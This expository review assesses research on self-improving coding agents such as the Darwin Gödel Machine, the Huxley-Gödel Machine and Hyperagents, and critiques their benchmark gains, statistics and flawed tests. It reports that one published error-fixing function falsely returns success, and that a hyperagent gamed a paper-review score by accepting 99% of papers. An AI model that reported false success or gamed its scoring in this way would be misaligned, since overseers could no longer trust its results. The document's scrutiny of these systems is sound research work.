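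The agent from the Polyglot search transferred much less well. It gained about nine tasks out of 200 on SWE-bench, and with either Claude model its advantage on Polyglot shrank to just over one point. Zhang and colleagues also take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot gains are weak support. The search may have mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini. Giving the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, so switching to a better model helped slightly more than the whole search did.

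Another search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. On the other languages, the resulting agent performed about as well as one developed on all six languages, and it clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider. These evaluations cover different models, benchmarks and languages, but every task is a programming problem with automatic tests, so they don't show whether the scaffold would help with work that is harder to check.

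### How much of the gain is real?

A rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck, since chance moves a score on 200 tasks by only a few points. The differences between versions of the DGM are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Since one good early change can affect a whole run, a single run of each reduced version is weak evidence of how that version would usually perform.

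SICA's scores show how noisy small tests can be. Its last four versions solved 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% of the 50 SWE-bench tasks. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between versions, but the headline figure of 53% is the highest of 16 measurements, so chance may have inflated it.

As in model merging, picking the highest scorer on the search tasks inflates the result, and the Polyglot scores give a rough estimate of how much. The starting agent scored almost the same on the 50 search tasks as on the full benchmark, but the best agent scored 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. About 30% of its apparent gain over the starting agent therefore disappeared, even though the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. The main SWE-bench result can't be checked this way because Zhang and colleagues did not report the best agent's score on the other 300 tasks.

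The SWE-bench tasks were also less varied than the full benchmark. The first 60 all come from two projects, Django, a tool for building websites, and Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation. The full set of 200 adds only the astronomy library Astropy, and about three quarters of the 200 tasks come from Django. An agent that suits Django would do well on this set but might not do well on the benchmark's nine other projects.

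The gains also depend on the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple one so that improvements would be easy to see. OpenHands reached 51.0% with the same model, so the DGM seems to have recovered performance that the model could already deliver in a good scaffold. That is an achievement for an automated search, but it is weaker evidence that the search could improve an agent that people had already tuned well. Similarly, Robeyns and colleagues say that a five-minute limit probably lowered SICA's first scores, and that much of its early improvement came from faster editing.

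The final DGM agent also does more work on each task, because it makes up to three attempts and picks one. If the starting agent had an independent 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, then with three attempts and a perfect way of picking the right one, it would solve $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of tasks. The real figure would be lower, because the agent would fail some tasks on every attempt and could not use the hidden tests to choose. A fair comparison should still give the starting agent three attempts, and none of the reduced versions in the table provides that control.

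Unequal spending also weakens the comparison between versions. Each ran for 80 iterations, but the full DGM cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues argue that steady improvement is worth the extra money and that the cheaper versions had levelled off. They may be right, but they did not test this by giving every version the same budget.

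### Flaws in the benchmark

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and recommended in February 2026 that people use SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks or their solutions have appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, where the research organization reports its own evaluations, now carries the label "Flawed".

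Faulty tests probably lowered the scores of both the starting agent and the best agent, so they are unlikely to explain the DGM's gain. Contamination is harder to rule out. Both agents used the same Claude model, but better editing tools could help it apply fixes it had memorized from its training data, and some of the gain might then disappear on new tasks. The rise from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot is evidence that contamination doesn't explain the whole gain, since Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

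Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would accept. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects, including Sphinx, review fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The review did not cover the DGM's own fixes, but the DGM's outer score counts only passed tests, so the search does not directly favour code that maintainers would accept.

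Switching benchmarks does not remove these problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken as well.

### Scaffolds for stronger models

The newest model in the DGM tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. A stronger model may need its scaffold less, or it may make better use of good tools, and the DGM tests contain examples of both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the SWE-bench scaffold than its predecessor did, while the Polyglot scaffold barely improved either Claude model.

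SICA's starting agent also did worse on reasoning problems than o3-mini alone, even though it could pass questions to that model. o3-mini scored 87% on a set of competition maths problems and 79% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the agent averaged 76% across the two. Self-editing brought little improvement. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude scaffolding meant to encourage reasoning can interrupt a model that has already learned to reason well.

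Later systems with higher starting scores have generally reported smaller gains. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives these results on SWE-bench Verified, to which the last column adds the share of previously failed tasks that the improvement removed:

| System | What it changes | Before (%) | After (%) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Agent code | 20.0 | 50.0 | 38 |
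| SICA | Agent code | 17.0 | 53.0 | 43 |
| MemCoder | Memory of past code changes | 68.4 | 77.8 | 30 |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools made while it works | 70.6 | 75.4 | 16 |
| SWE-Pruner | Which text the model receives | 70.6 | 72.0 | 5 |

The table cannot isolate the effect of a stronger model, because the systems use different methods and models, and the DGM and SICA used only part of the benchmark. It does suggest that scaffolds can still help agents that already solve about 70% of the tasks. Some of the decline may also come from the benchmark. If at least 16% of its tasks reject correct solutions, an agent that starts at 70% has little room to improve honestly.

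Higher scores from newer self-editing agents don't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's either. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two later systems that reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, but neither used the DGM's model. To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to run the DGM's starting agent and its best agent on the same current model, with the same number of attempts, on tasks people wrote after the model's training ended.

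## Does a better coding score make an agent better at improving itself?

The DGM favours parents with high scores on coding tasks. This makes sense if agents that are good at fixing other people's software are also good at improving their own. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are, because an agent improves itself by editing its own code repository, which is a coding task. If they are right, one benchmark measures both abilities, and each gain in score should make the next one easier.

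But improving an agent involves more than writing code. A benchmark task comes with a description of the bug, and tests then show whether the fix worked. An agent that improves itself must also find its most important weakness and choose a change that may help only several generations later. In the DGM, o1 does most of this diagnosis, and the agent can't edit that step. An agent could therefore get better at carrying out requests without getting better at deciding what to change.

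### Comparing agents with their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption on finished searches. For each agent, they compared its own score with the best score among its descendants. The table shows the correlations, which give more weight to agents with more tests:

| Search | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
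| DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Squaring these numbers shows that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Higher-scoring agents tended to have better descendants, but there were many exceptions. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

The correlations are rough estimates. Some agents had attempted only a few tasks, so their scores were noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying abilities match. The number of agents was also small. Each search in the main experiments allowed 800 task attempts. SICA tests every agent on all 60 tasks, so it could test only 13 agents. If the correlations come from those searches, a few unusual agents could have changed them a lot.

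### Scoring a whole family

Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its family. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, and the new measure is clade-metaproductivity, or CMP:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},a)}\left[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\,a)} U(a')\right]$$

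Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current family tree of agents, $a$ is a candidate for the next parent, and $\pi$ is the search procedure. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that final tree, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. CMP is the expected score of the best agent in $a$'s final clade if $a$ becomes the next parent. This form assumes the search can identify the best agent. The general definition uses whichever agent the search would select.

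Nobody can know CMP in advance, so HGM estimates it by pooling all tests in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

The two counts cover the successes and failures of $a$ and all its descendants. The estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues calculated these correlations without the agent's own tests or the branch containing the best descendant, because those results would have included part of what the estimate was meant to predict.

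However, each correlation appears to come from a different search tree. For both SICA and the DGM, the predictor was the agent's own score, yet the correlations on SWE-bench were 0.44 and 0.29, so the tree itself evidently affects the result. Applying both predictors to the same tree would give a cleaner comparison.

### How HGM chooses

At each step, HGM either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task, whereas the DGM tests each new agent straight away. HGM creates an agent when $N^{0.6}$ is at least the current number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents.

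To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent and takes the agent with the highest draw:

$$x_a \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+n^C_{\text{success}}(a)),\; \tau(1+n^C_{\text{failure}}(a))\big)$$

The draws centre roughly on the clade's success rate. They vary widely for a clade with few tests and less for a well-tested one, so clades with uncertain success rates are still sometimes chosen. This method is called Thompson sampling. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows during the search and makes the draws less random.

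HGM uses the same method to decide which agent to test next, but with each agent's own successes and failures. Strong agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their clade's pooled rate. At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest estimate at the low end of its plausible success rates, so an agent that solved three tasks out of three would not automatically win.

### A worked example

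Suppose agent A solves 40 of 100 tasks, and its two children solve 45 and 50. Agent B solves 48, and its children solve 44 and 46.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score (%) | 40 | 48 |
| Best descendant (%) | 50 | 46 |
| Pooled rate for the clade (%) | 45 | 46 |

B has the higher score, and the DGM's rule would make it about 1.7 times as likely as A to be the next parent. But A looks better when judged by descendants, because both of its children improved on it while both of B's children did worse than B.

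HGM's estimate still slightly favours B because the pooled rate includes A's own weak result. The rate is $(40+45+50)/300$, or 45%, for A's clade and $(48+44+46)/300$, or 46%, for B's. The gap is small enough that A would still get the higher draw about 40% of the time early in a search.

Further tests would raise A's estimate, because HGM gives more of them to the strongest agents. If A's better child and B itself each attempted another 200 tasks at the same success rates, the pooled rates would become 47.0% for A's clade and 46.8% for B's. HGM's estimate for each clade therefore moves slowly towards the success rate of that clade's best agent.

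### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, under these conditions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or what happened before.
- The machine knows exactly how useful each agent is.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses one unit of it.
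- Searching for proofs costs nothing.

In this setting, a Gödel machine repeatedly chooses whether to keep the parent or switch to its child. The exact CMP of each option is the expected final result of choosing it, so choosing the option with the higher CMP gives the same decision as the machine's proof.

These conditions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, including the single lifetime and the time the proof search itself takes. The theorem also requires the exact CMP, whereas HGM has only an estimate from past tests. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants but doesn't guarantee that HGM will choose well.

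### HGM's results

Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and HGM from the same starting agent and gave each 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the self-modifications and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two Qwen3-Coder models filled these roles.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
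| SICA | 50.0 | Stuck in repeated errors | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. The Polyglot percentages would fit a set of 59 tasks, in which case HGM's lead there is also two tasks. With one result per method, chance could easily explain differences of this size.

The saving in computing time is much larger, but it doesn't all come from judging agents by their descendants. HGM also creates and tests agents in parallel, which would shorten a search under any rule for choosing parents. The experiments, including those with the DGM and SICA, cost about $5,000 in total.

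A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 task attempts. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, including 207 that the search had not used. On those 207, the winning agent scored 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%, so much of the gain carried over to new tasks.

SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% on the same tasks with the same model, solving one fewer task. This result supports the claim that HGM can match a good human design. It is weaker evidence about whether HGM's agents became better at improving themselves, because the experiment didn't give an early and a late agent the same program to improve.

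Wang and colleagues highlight one agent that makes several self-modifications in response to a single instruction, which they see as a way of creating further levels of self-improvement. But in the published code, a function that is supposed to fix errors automatically only writes messages about what it would do, then returns a result that counts as success.

### Letting the agent edit its editor

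HGM changes how a search picks parents, while *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes what each parent can edit. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who also worked on the DGM, wrote it with colleagues including researchers at Meta. They accept that getting better at coding tasks can make an agent better at modifying itself, but they don't think this holds for tasks in general. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

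A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite both. The meta agent starts with an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it has access to earlier results and the number of iterations left. It now decides what to change, instead of o1. The archive works as before, and the language models, tasks, scoring and rule for choosing parents stay fixed in the main experiments.

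The new freedom gave hyperagents no visible advantage over the original DGM on coding. With the DGM's settings on Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original DGM had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, respectively.

Two other tasks gave a clearer contrast. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, which a standard reinforcement learning rule then uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used reward functions for walking, while the final test asked for one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below run from 0 upwards and are medians of five runs for each search method:

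| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customized by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Full hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and the two reduced versions, but their lead over the hand-customized DGM was not statistically significant on either task. This suggests that an editable meta agent can replace some of the human work of adapting the DGM to a new task.

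The starting scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and with only two options, any correctly formatted answer has a good chance of being right. At one point, a hyperagent accepted 99% of papers and was still right about 49% of the time. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could therefore come from learning to give an answer that the scoring program can read.

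### Measuring the ability to improve

To test the meta agent more directly, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} S(A') - S(A)$$

The metric imp@k measures how good a meta agent $M$ already is at improving other agents. $M$ stays fixed while it makes up to $k$ new task agents from a starting task agent $A$ and its descendants. The metric is the best new agent's gain over $A$ in $S$, the score on a fixed set of tasks. The researchers chose the best agent by its score on validation tasks and measured its gain on separate test tasks.

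The test used a third kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, which the researchers compare with an expert's grade. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics searches, neither of which had involved this task.

They took one hyperagent from each search, chosen for its descendants' gains instead of its own score. The selection formula multiplies each descendant's gain over the agent by 0.6 for every generation between them, then averages the results. In the earlier example, A would get $0.6 \times 7.5$, or 4.5 points, and B would get $0.6 \times (-3)$, or −1.8, so the formula would choose A even though its own score is lower.

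A transferred hyperagent brings both a task agent and a meta agent, either of which might help. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by undoing the changes to one part and keeping the changes to the other:

| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
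| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all of the difference in results. Only one run without it reached the range of results from runs with it. Agents from the customized DGM had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task, so whatever helped them on the earlier tasks did not carry over to this one.

The code suggests some of what the meta agents had learned. Some tracked scores across generations, stored notes on why changes had worked or failed, and checked whether a task agent was giving nearly everything the same label. In one set of notes, an early reviewer was described as accurate but too harsh, and a later correction as having made it far too lenient. The next change tried to combine the strengths of two earlier versions. These methods are useful on almost any task, which would explain why they transferred.

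### Is this recursive improvement?

The transfer test closely resembles the direct check for grade three, which gives an old and a new searcher the same starting point and budget. The new meta agents clearly did better, which is good evidence that a system can improve part of its own improvement process. The size and durability of the effect are less certain.

The starting task agent scored 0.0 on maths grading because its answers were unreadable, while ProofAutoGrader, a grader made up mainly of one human-written prompt, scored 0.670. A meta agent could therefore get most of the 0.630 by repairing the output and writing a sensible prompt. The original meta agent usually failed to do even that in 50 attempts, so the difference in ability is real, but it may be more about making basic repairs than sophisticated improvements.

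A harder test would start with a task agent that already works. Zhang and colleagues ran one such search, starting from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They don't report a matching search with the original meta agent, so it is unclear how much the transferred one contributed.

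The methods ran for the same number of iterations but did not necessarily use the same amount of compute. A meta agent may learn to call the language model more often in each iteration, up to a time limit, and could run a small search within a single iteration. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing methods at equal token counts, cost or running time. Until someone does, more work per iteration remains a possible explanation for part of the higher imp@50.

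They also tested whether the improvements would keep building on one another. This time the meta agents could continue to edit themselves while they worked on maths grading. The transferred hyperagents had a head start, but after 200 iterations their searches reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for searches from the original hyperagent. The difference was not statistically significant.

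With only five runs per method, even the significant results need some caution. The results were compared with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose exact two-sided version can't give a p-value below 0.0625 for five pairs. The reported values below 0.05 must therefore come from a one-sided test or an approximation. This matters little for the large gap in the transfer test, but narrower differences are hard to judge.

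In another experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice and invented versions of upper confidence bound selection, a standard method that gives a bonus to options with few trials. The average score over paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the usual human-made rule. None of these differences was significant, so there is no evidence yet that the system can improve how it chooses parents.

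Zhang and colleagues write that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations and that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They suspect the fixed tasks and scoring may be part of the reason.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on self-improvement. If the language model and all outside resources stay fixed and computable, a single fixed program can simulate the whole process, including every change to the improver. Self-editing therefore can't let the system solve problems that no program with those resources could solve. But this limit concerns what is possible in principle, whereas recursive improvement is mostly about speed and compute. A system within the limit could still find each new improvement with much less compute than the last.

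### Sharing experience between agents

Self-improvement may depend on whether an agent knows what other agents have tried, as well as on its coding skill and whether its meta agent is editable. In the DGM, a useful tool invented in one branch of the family tree doesn't reach the other branches. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects two parents at a time and gives each of them both parents' past code changes, failed attempts, logs and test results. Each parent then edits its own code.

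Parents are ranked by $\alpha_i\sqrt{\mathrm{nov}(i)}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score and $\mathrm{nov}(i)$ measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the four agents most similar to it. For example, an agent with a score of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.15 and ranks above one with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.12. The score still matters most, partly because Weng and colleagues also assume that agents that code well will modify themselves well.

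The paper reports that its new system rose from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while its version of the DGM reached 56.7% after the same number of new agents. On Polyglot, the new system reached 88.3% and the DGM 68.3%. A search cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

These figures overstate what the agents' own changes achieved. Both systems switched from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the rise reflects both a better scaffold and a better model. The comparison with the DGM may also mix test sets of 500 and 60 tasks, since a score of 71.0% is possible only on the larger set and 56.7% only on the smaller.

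In another experiment, Weng and colleagues put bugs into agents' code and counted the iterations the agents took to fix them. Over five trials, agents with sharing took an average of 1.4 iterations, compared with 5.0 for agents without it. The agents with sharing had an obvious advantage because they worked alongside a partner whose code did not have the bug. Even so, the result shows that success at self-modification can depend heavily on available information as well as on coding skill.

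### Results from other teams

Wang et al. and Weng et al. each ran the DGM for comparison with their own systems. Its scores rose in both cases, though a change of model contributed to the rise in Weng et al. The basic finding that a DGM-style search can improve a simple coding agent has therefore held up outside the original team and with newer models.

Neither team repeated the DGM's comparison with a fixed editor, so these reruns confirm that the search works but don't show how much of the gain comes from agents getting better at modifying themselves.

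## How can a narrow score produce a broadly useful learner?

Some of the searches described so far used a small set of tasks but produced a learner that also worked on very different ones. A search on toy grid worlds produced an update rule that could train agents to play Atari games, and a search on four sets of tiny images produced an optimizer that could train a language model. But VeLO came from a far more varied set of tasks and still did badly on large models. So the variety of tasks used in a search can't fully explain how broadly the resulting learner works.

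### Three kinds of breadth

This question involves three ranges of tasks. The scored range contains the tasks the outer loop uses to test its candidates. The usable range contains every task the learner's inputs and outputs allow it to run on. The successful range contains the tasks the learner does well on.

Learned Policy Gradient was scored on 15 toy environments. The rule can be used in any game with a fixed list of actions because it doesn't take the screen as input. It succeeds in some Atari games but not others.

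An optimizer that handles one weight at a time can run on any neural network because its designers chose those inputs and outputs. The search deserves credit only if the optimizer also trains those networks well. The interesting cases are those in which the optimizer works well on a much wider range of problems than the search scored it on.

### The argument

The case for expecting this to happen has four steps:

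1. The outer loop scores a learner after it has learned from a task's data.
2. The tasks differ in ways that the learner cannot know beforehand.
3. The search therefore favours learners that extract the missing information from the data.
4. Learners that extract information from data also work on tasks outside the search.

Each step can fail, and a small example shows how.

### Three curves and two rules

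Suppose the task is to minimize the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, starting from $x=1$. The number $h$ sets how sharply the loss curves, and the minimum is at $x=0$. The gradient is $hx$, so gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ turns $x$ into $(1-\alpha h)x$. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the result depends entirely on $h$:

| $h$ | Each step multiplies $x$ by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Solved in one step |
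| 1 | 0.9 | 44 steps to get within 0.01 of the minimum |
| 30 | −2 | Moves twice as far away with every step |

An adaptive rule starts with a small trial step, from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and compares the gradients $g_0$ and $g_1$ at the two points. The comparison gives an estimate of $h$, which sets the size of the next step:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{g_0-g_1}{x_0-x_1}, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - \frac{g_1}{\hat{h}}$$

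For $h=30$ and a trial step size of 0.01, $x$ moves from 1 to 0.7 and the gradient falls from 30 to 21. Dividing the change in the gradient by the change in $x$ gives $9/0.3$, or 30, as the estimate of $h$. The next step is $21/30$, or 0.7, which takes $x$ to the minimum at 0. The same rule also reaches the minimum in two steps for $h=1$ and $h=10$.

If the outer loop scores rules only on $h=10$, the fixed rule wins, because it needs one step and the adaptive rule needs two. If the outer loop uses all three values of $h$, the adaptive rule wins easily, because no single step size suits all three tasks. The second search therefore favors adaptation without anyone having to specify it as a goal.

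### Is there time to learn?

Searches for optimizers and reinforcement learning rules score candidates after learning, while evolutionary model merging tests each merged model without training it. Searches for coding agents fall in between. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent can gather information within each task by reading files and running tests before the benchmark scores its fix.

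Even when the score is measured after learning, the learner needs enough time to benefit from what it learns. If the three-curve search allowed only one step, the adaptive rule could never use its estimate, so the search would not favor rules that make one.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when learning pays in a simple game. An agent chooses $T$ times between two slot-machine arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$, drawn at the start of each game from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each payoff from this arm also varies around $\mu$. The best plan is to try the uncertain arm $n$ times and then settle on the arm that looks better, with $n$ chosen to give

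$$n^{*} = \underset{n}{\arg\max}\;\Big[-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\; p(\hat\mu>0)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after the trials. The first term is the average reward the agent gives up during the trials, and the second is the reward it earns afterwards if it switches to the uncertain arm.

In the easiest case, a single trial reveals $\mu$ exactly. If $\sigma_p=1$, the uncertain arm is better in about 16% of games. Trying it lowers the expected reward by 1 on that turn and raises it by about 0.083 on each remaining turn, so a trial is worthwhile only in games longer than about 13 turns. If $\sigma_p=0.5$, good arms are so rare that a trial is worthwhile only in games longer than about 230 turns. In shorter games, the best agent always takes the safe arm and learns nothing.

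Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on many versions of this game. The networks explored in roughly the conditions where the formula favours exploration and ignored the uncertain arm elsewhere. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights on a version that was near the boundary but still rewarded learning more than not learning. Some networks learned to explore, while others ended up not exploring at all. A search can therefore miss an adaptive learner even when that learner would score higher.

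### Can the learner recognize the task?

A rule could also score well in the three-curve search by memorizing step sizes. Every run starts at $x=1$, where the gradient equals $h$, so the rule could store the right step size for a gradient of 1, 10 or 30. It would solve each task in one step and beat the adaptive rule, but it would have no step size stored for $h=5$. Starting each run from a random point would prevent this, because a gradient of 30 could then mean $h=30$ at $x=1$ or $h=10$ at $x=3$.

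*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in neural networks. In one example, each task is to work out how far a particular object has been rotated from its standard position. The network gets some labelled pictures of the object and then a new picture. If the search uses only a few objects, the network can memorize each one's standard position, recognize the object in the new picture and ignore the labelled pictures. It then scores well in the search but fails on an unfamiliar object.

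They define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat{y}^{*};\, D \mid x^{*}, \theta) = 0$$

where $\hat{y}^{*}$ is the prediction, $D$ is the task's own data, $x^{*}$ is the new input and $\theta$ is everything the outer loop has learned. The equation means that $D$ has no influence on the prediction once $x^{*}$ and $\theta$ are fixed. In some of their experiments, standard methods performed close to chance on new tasks for this reason.

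One remedy is to design tasks so that no fixed answer solves them all. In image classification, researchers often shuffle the labels, so that cats are class 1 in one task and class 4 in another, and the network has to use the examples to find out what the labels mean. But shuffling isn't always possible. If a system suggests medicines and each patient is a task, for example, nobody can randomly reassign medicines to symptoms. Yin and colleagues, who give this example, instead penalize the information stored in $\theta$, which discourages the network from memorizing tasks and pushes it towards using $D$. This substantially improved results, although the version that limits information in the network's activations sometimes failed to prevent memorization.

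Coding benchmarks can offer a similar shortcut. Most tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main search came from Django, so an agent could have scored higher by having assumptions about that project built in.

### How much variety is enough?

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) measured how the result of a search changes as the number of tasks grows. The learner was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It received a series of labelled images and had to predict the label of one more. It learned each task without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

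In one experiment, every training task came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled by a random matrix and the labels shuffled. A network trained on few tasks memorized them all, and extra examples didn't help. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which training task it had been given, but still failed on new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it could learn new tasks, including ones made from a different dataset.

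Although the network had trained only on digits, it correctly classified 62% of images from a set of clothing pictures after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a network that learned the same examples by gradient descent. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 19%, where guessing would give 10%. Another type of network, an LSTM, reached only 25% even on digits. Kirsch and colleagues attribute such differences to memory, because the amount a learner can store about the current task limits how much it can learn from it.

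The 8,192 tasks all came from one dataset, so a large number of tasks doesn't require a large amount of data. How much the tasks differ also matters, and Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated this from the number of tasks in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a hidden direction $w$ in ten dimensions, and a transformer had to predict $w^{\top}x$ for a new $x$ after seeing examples. They drew the training directions from a cap around one central direction and tested the network on directions all the way round to the opposite side.

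When the training cap reached less than about 120° from its centre, the network did well inside the cap and worse outside. With larger caps, it did about equally well on every direction. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, so the search left out only a small share of the tasks, but some of the missing directions were up to 60° from the nearest training task. Networks trained on 45° caps, which contain less than 1% of all directions, also had limited success outside the cap.

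Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 directions, drawn from caps of different sizes, to compare the effects of number and spread. Too few directions led to memorization. Networks trained on many directions from a small cap could learn new tasks only inside that cap. Networks could learn new tasks everywhere only when trained on many directions from a wide cap. For a search over coding agents, the equivalent result would be that another thousand Django bugs can't replace tasks from other projects.

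When the cap was small and examples were few, the specialized networks beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for such problems, just as the fixed step beats the adaptive rule on $h=10$. If a search uses a narrow set of tasks and allows little time for learning, a specialist is the correct choice by the search's own score.

Goddard and colleagues also compared the networks with a statistically optimal learner that is given the exact set of directions the training tasks can have. On tasks outside the cap, this learner can at best choose the nearest direction inside it. The trained networks did better on those tasks because they did not match the optimal learner. Their breadth was a side effect of imperfect training, so a more powerful search on the same tasks could produce a narrower learner.

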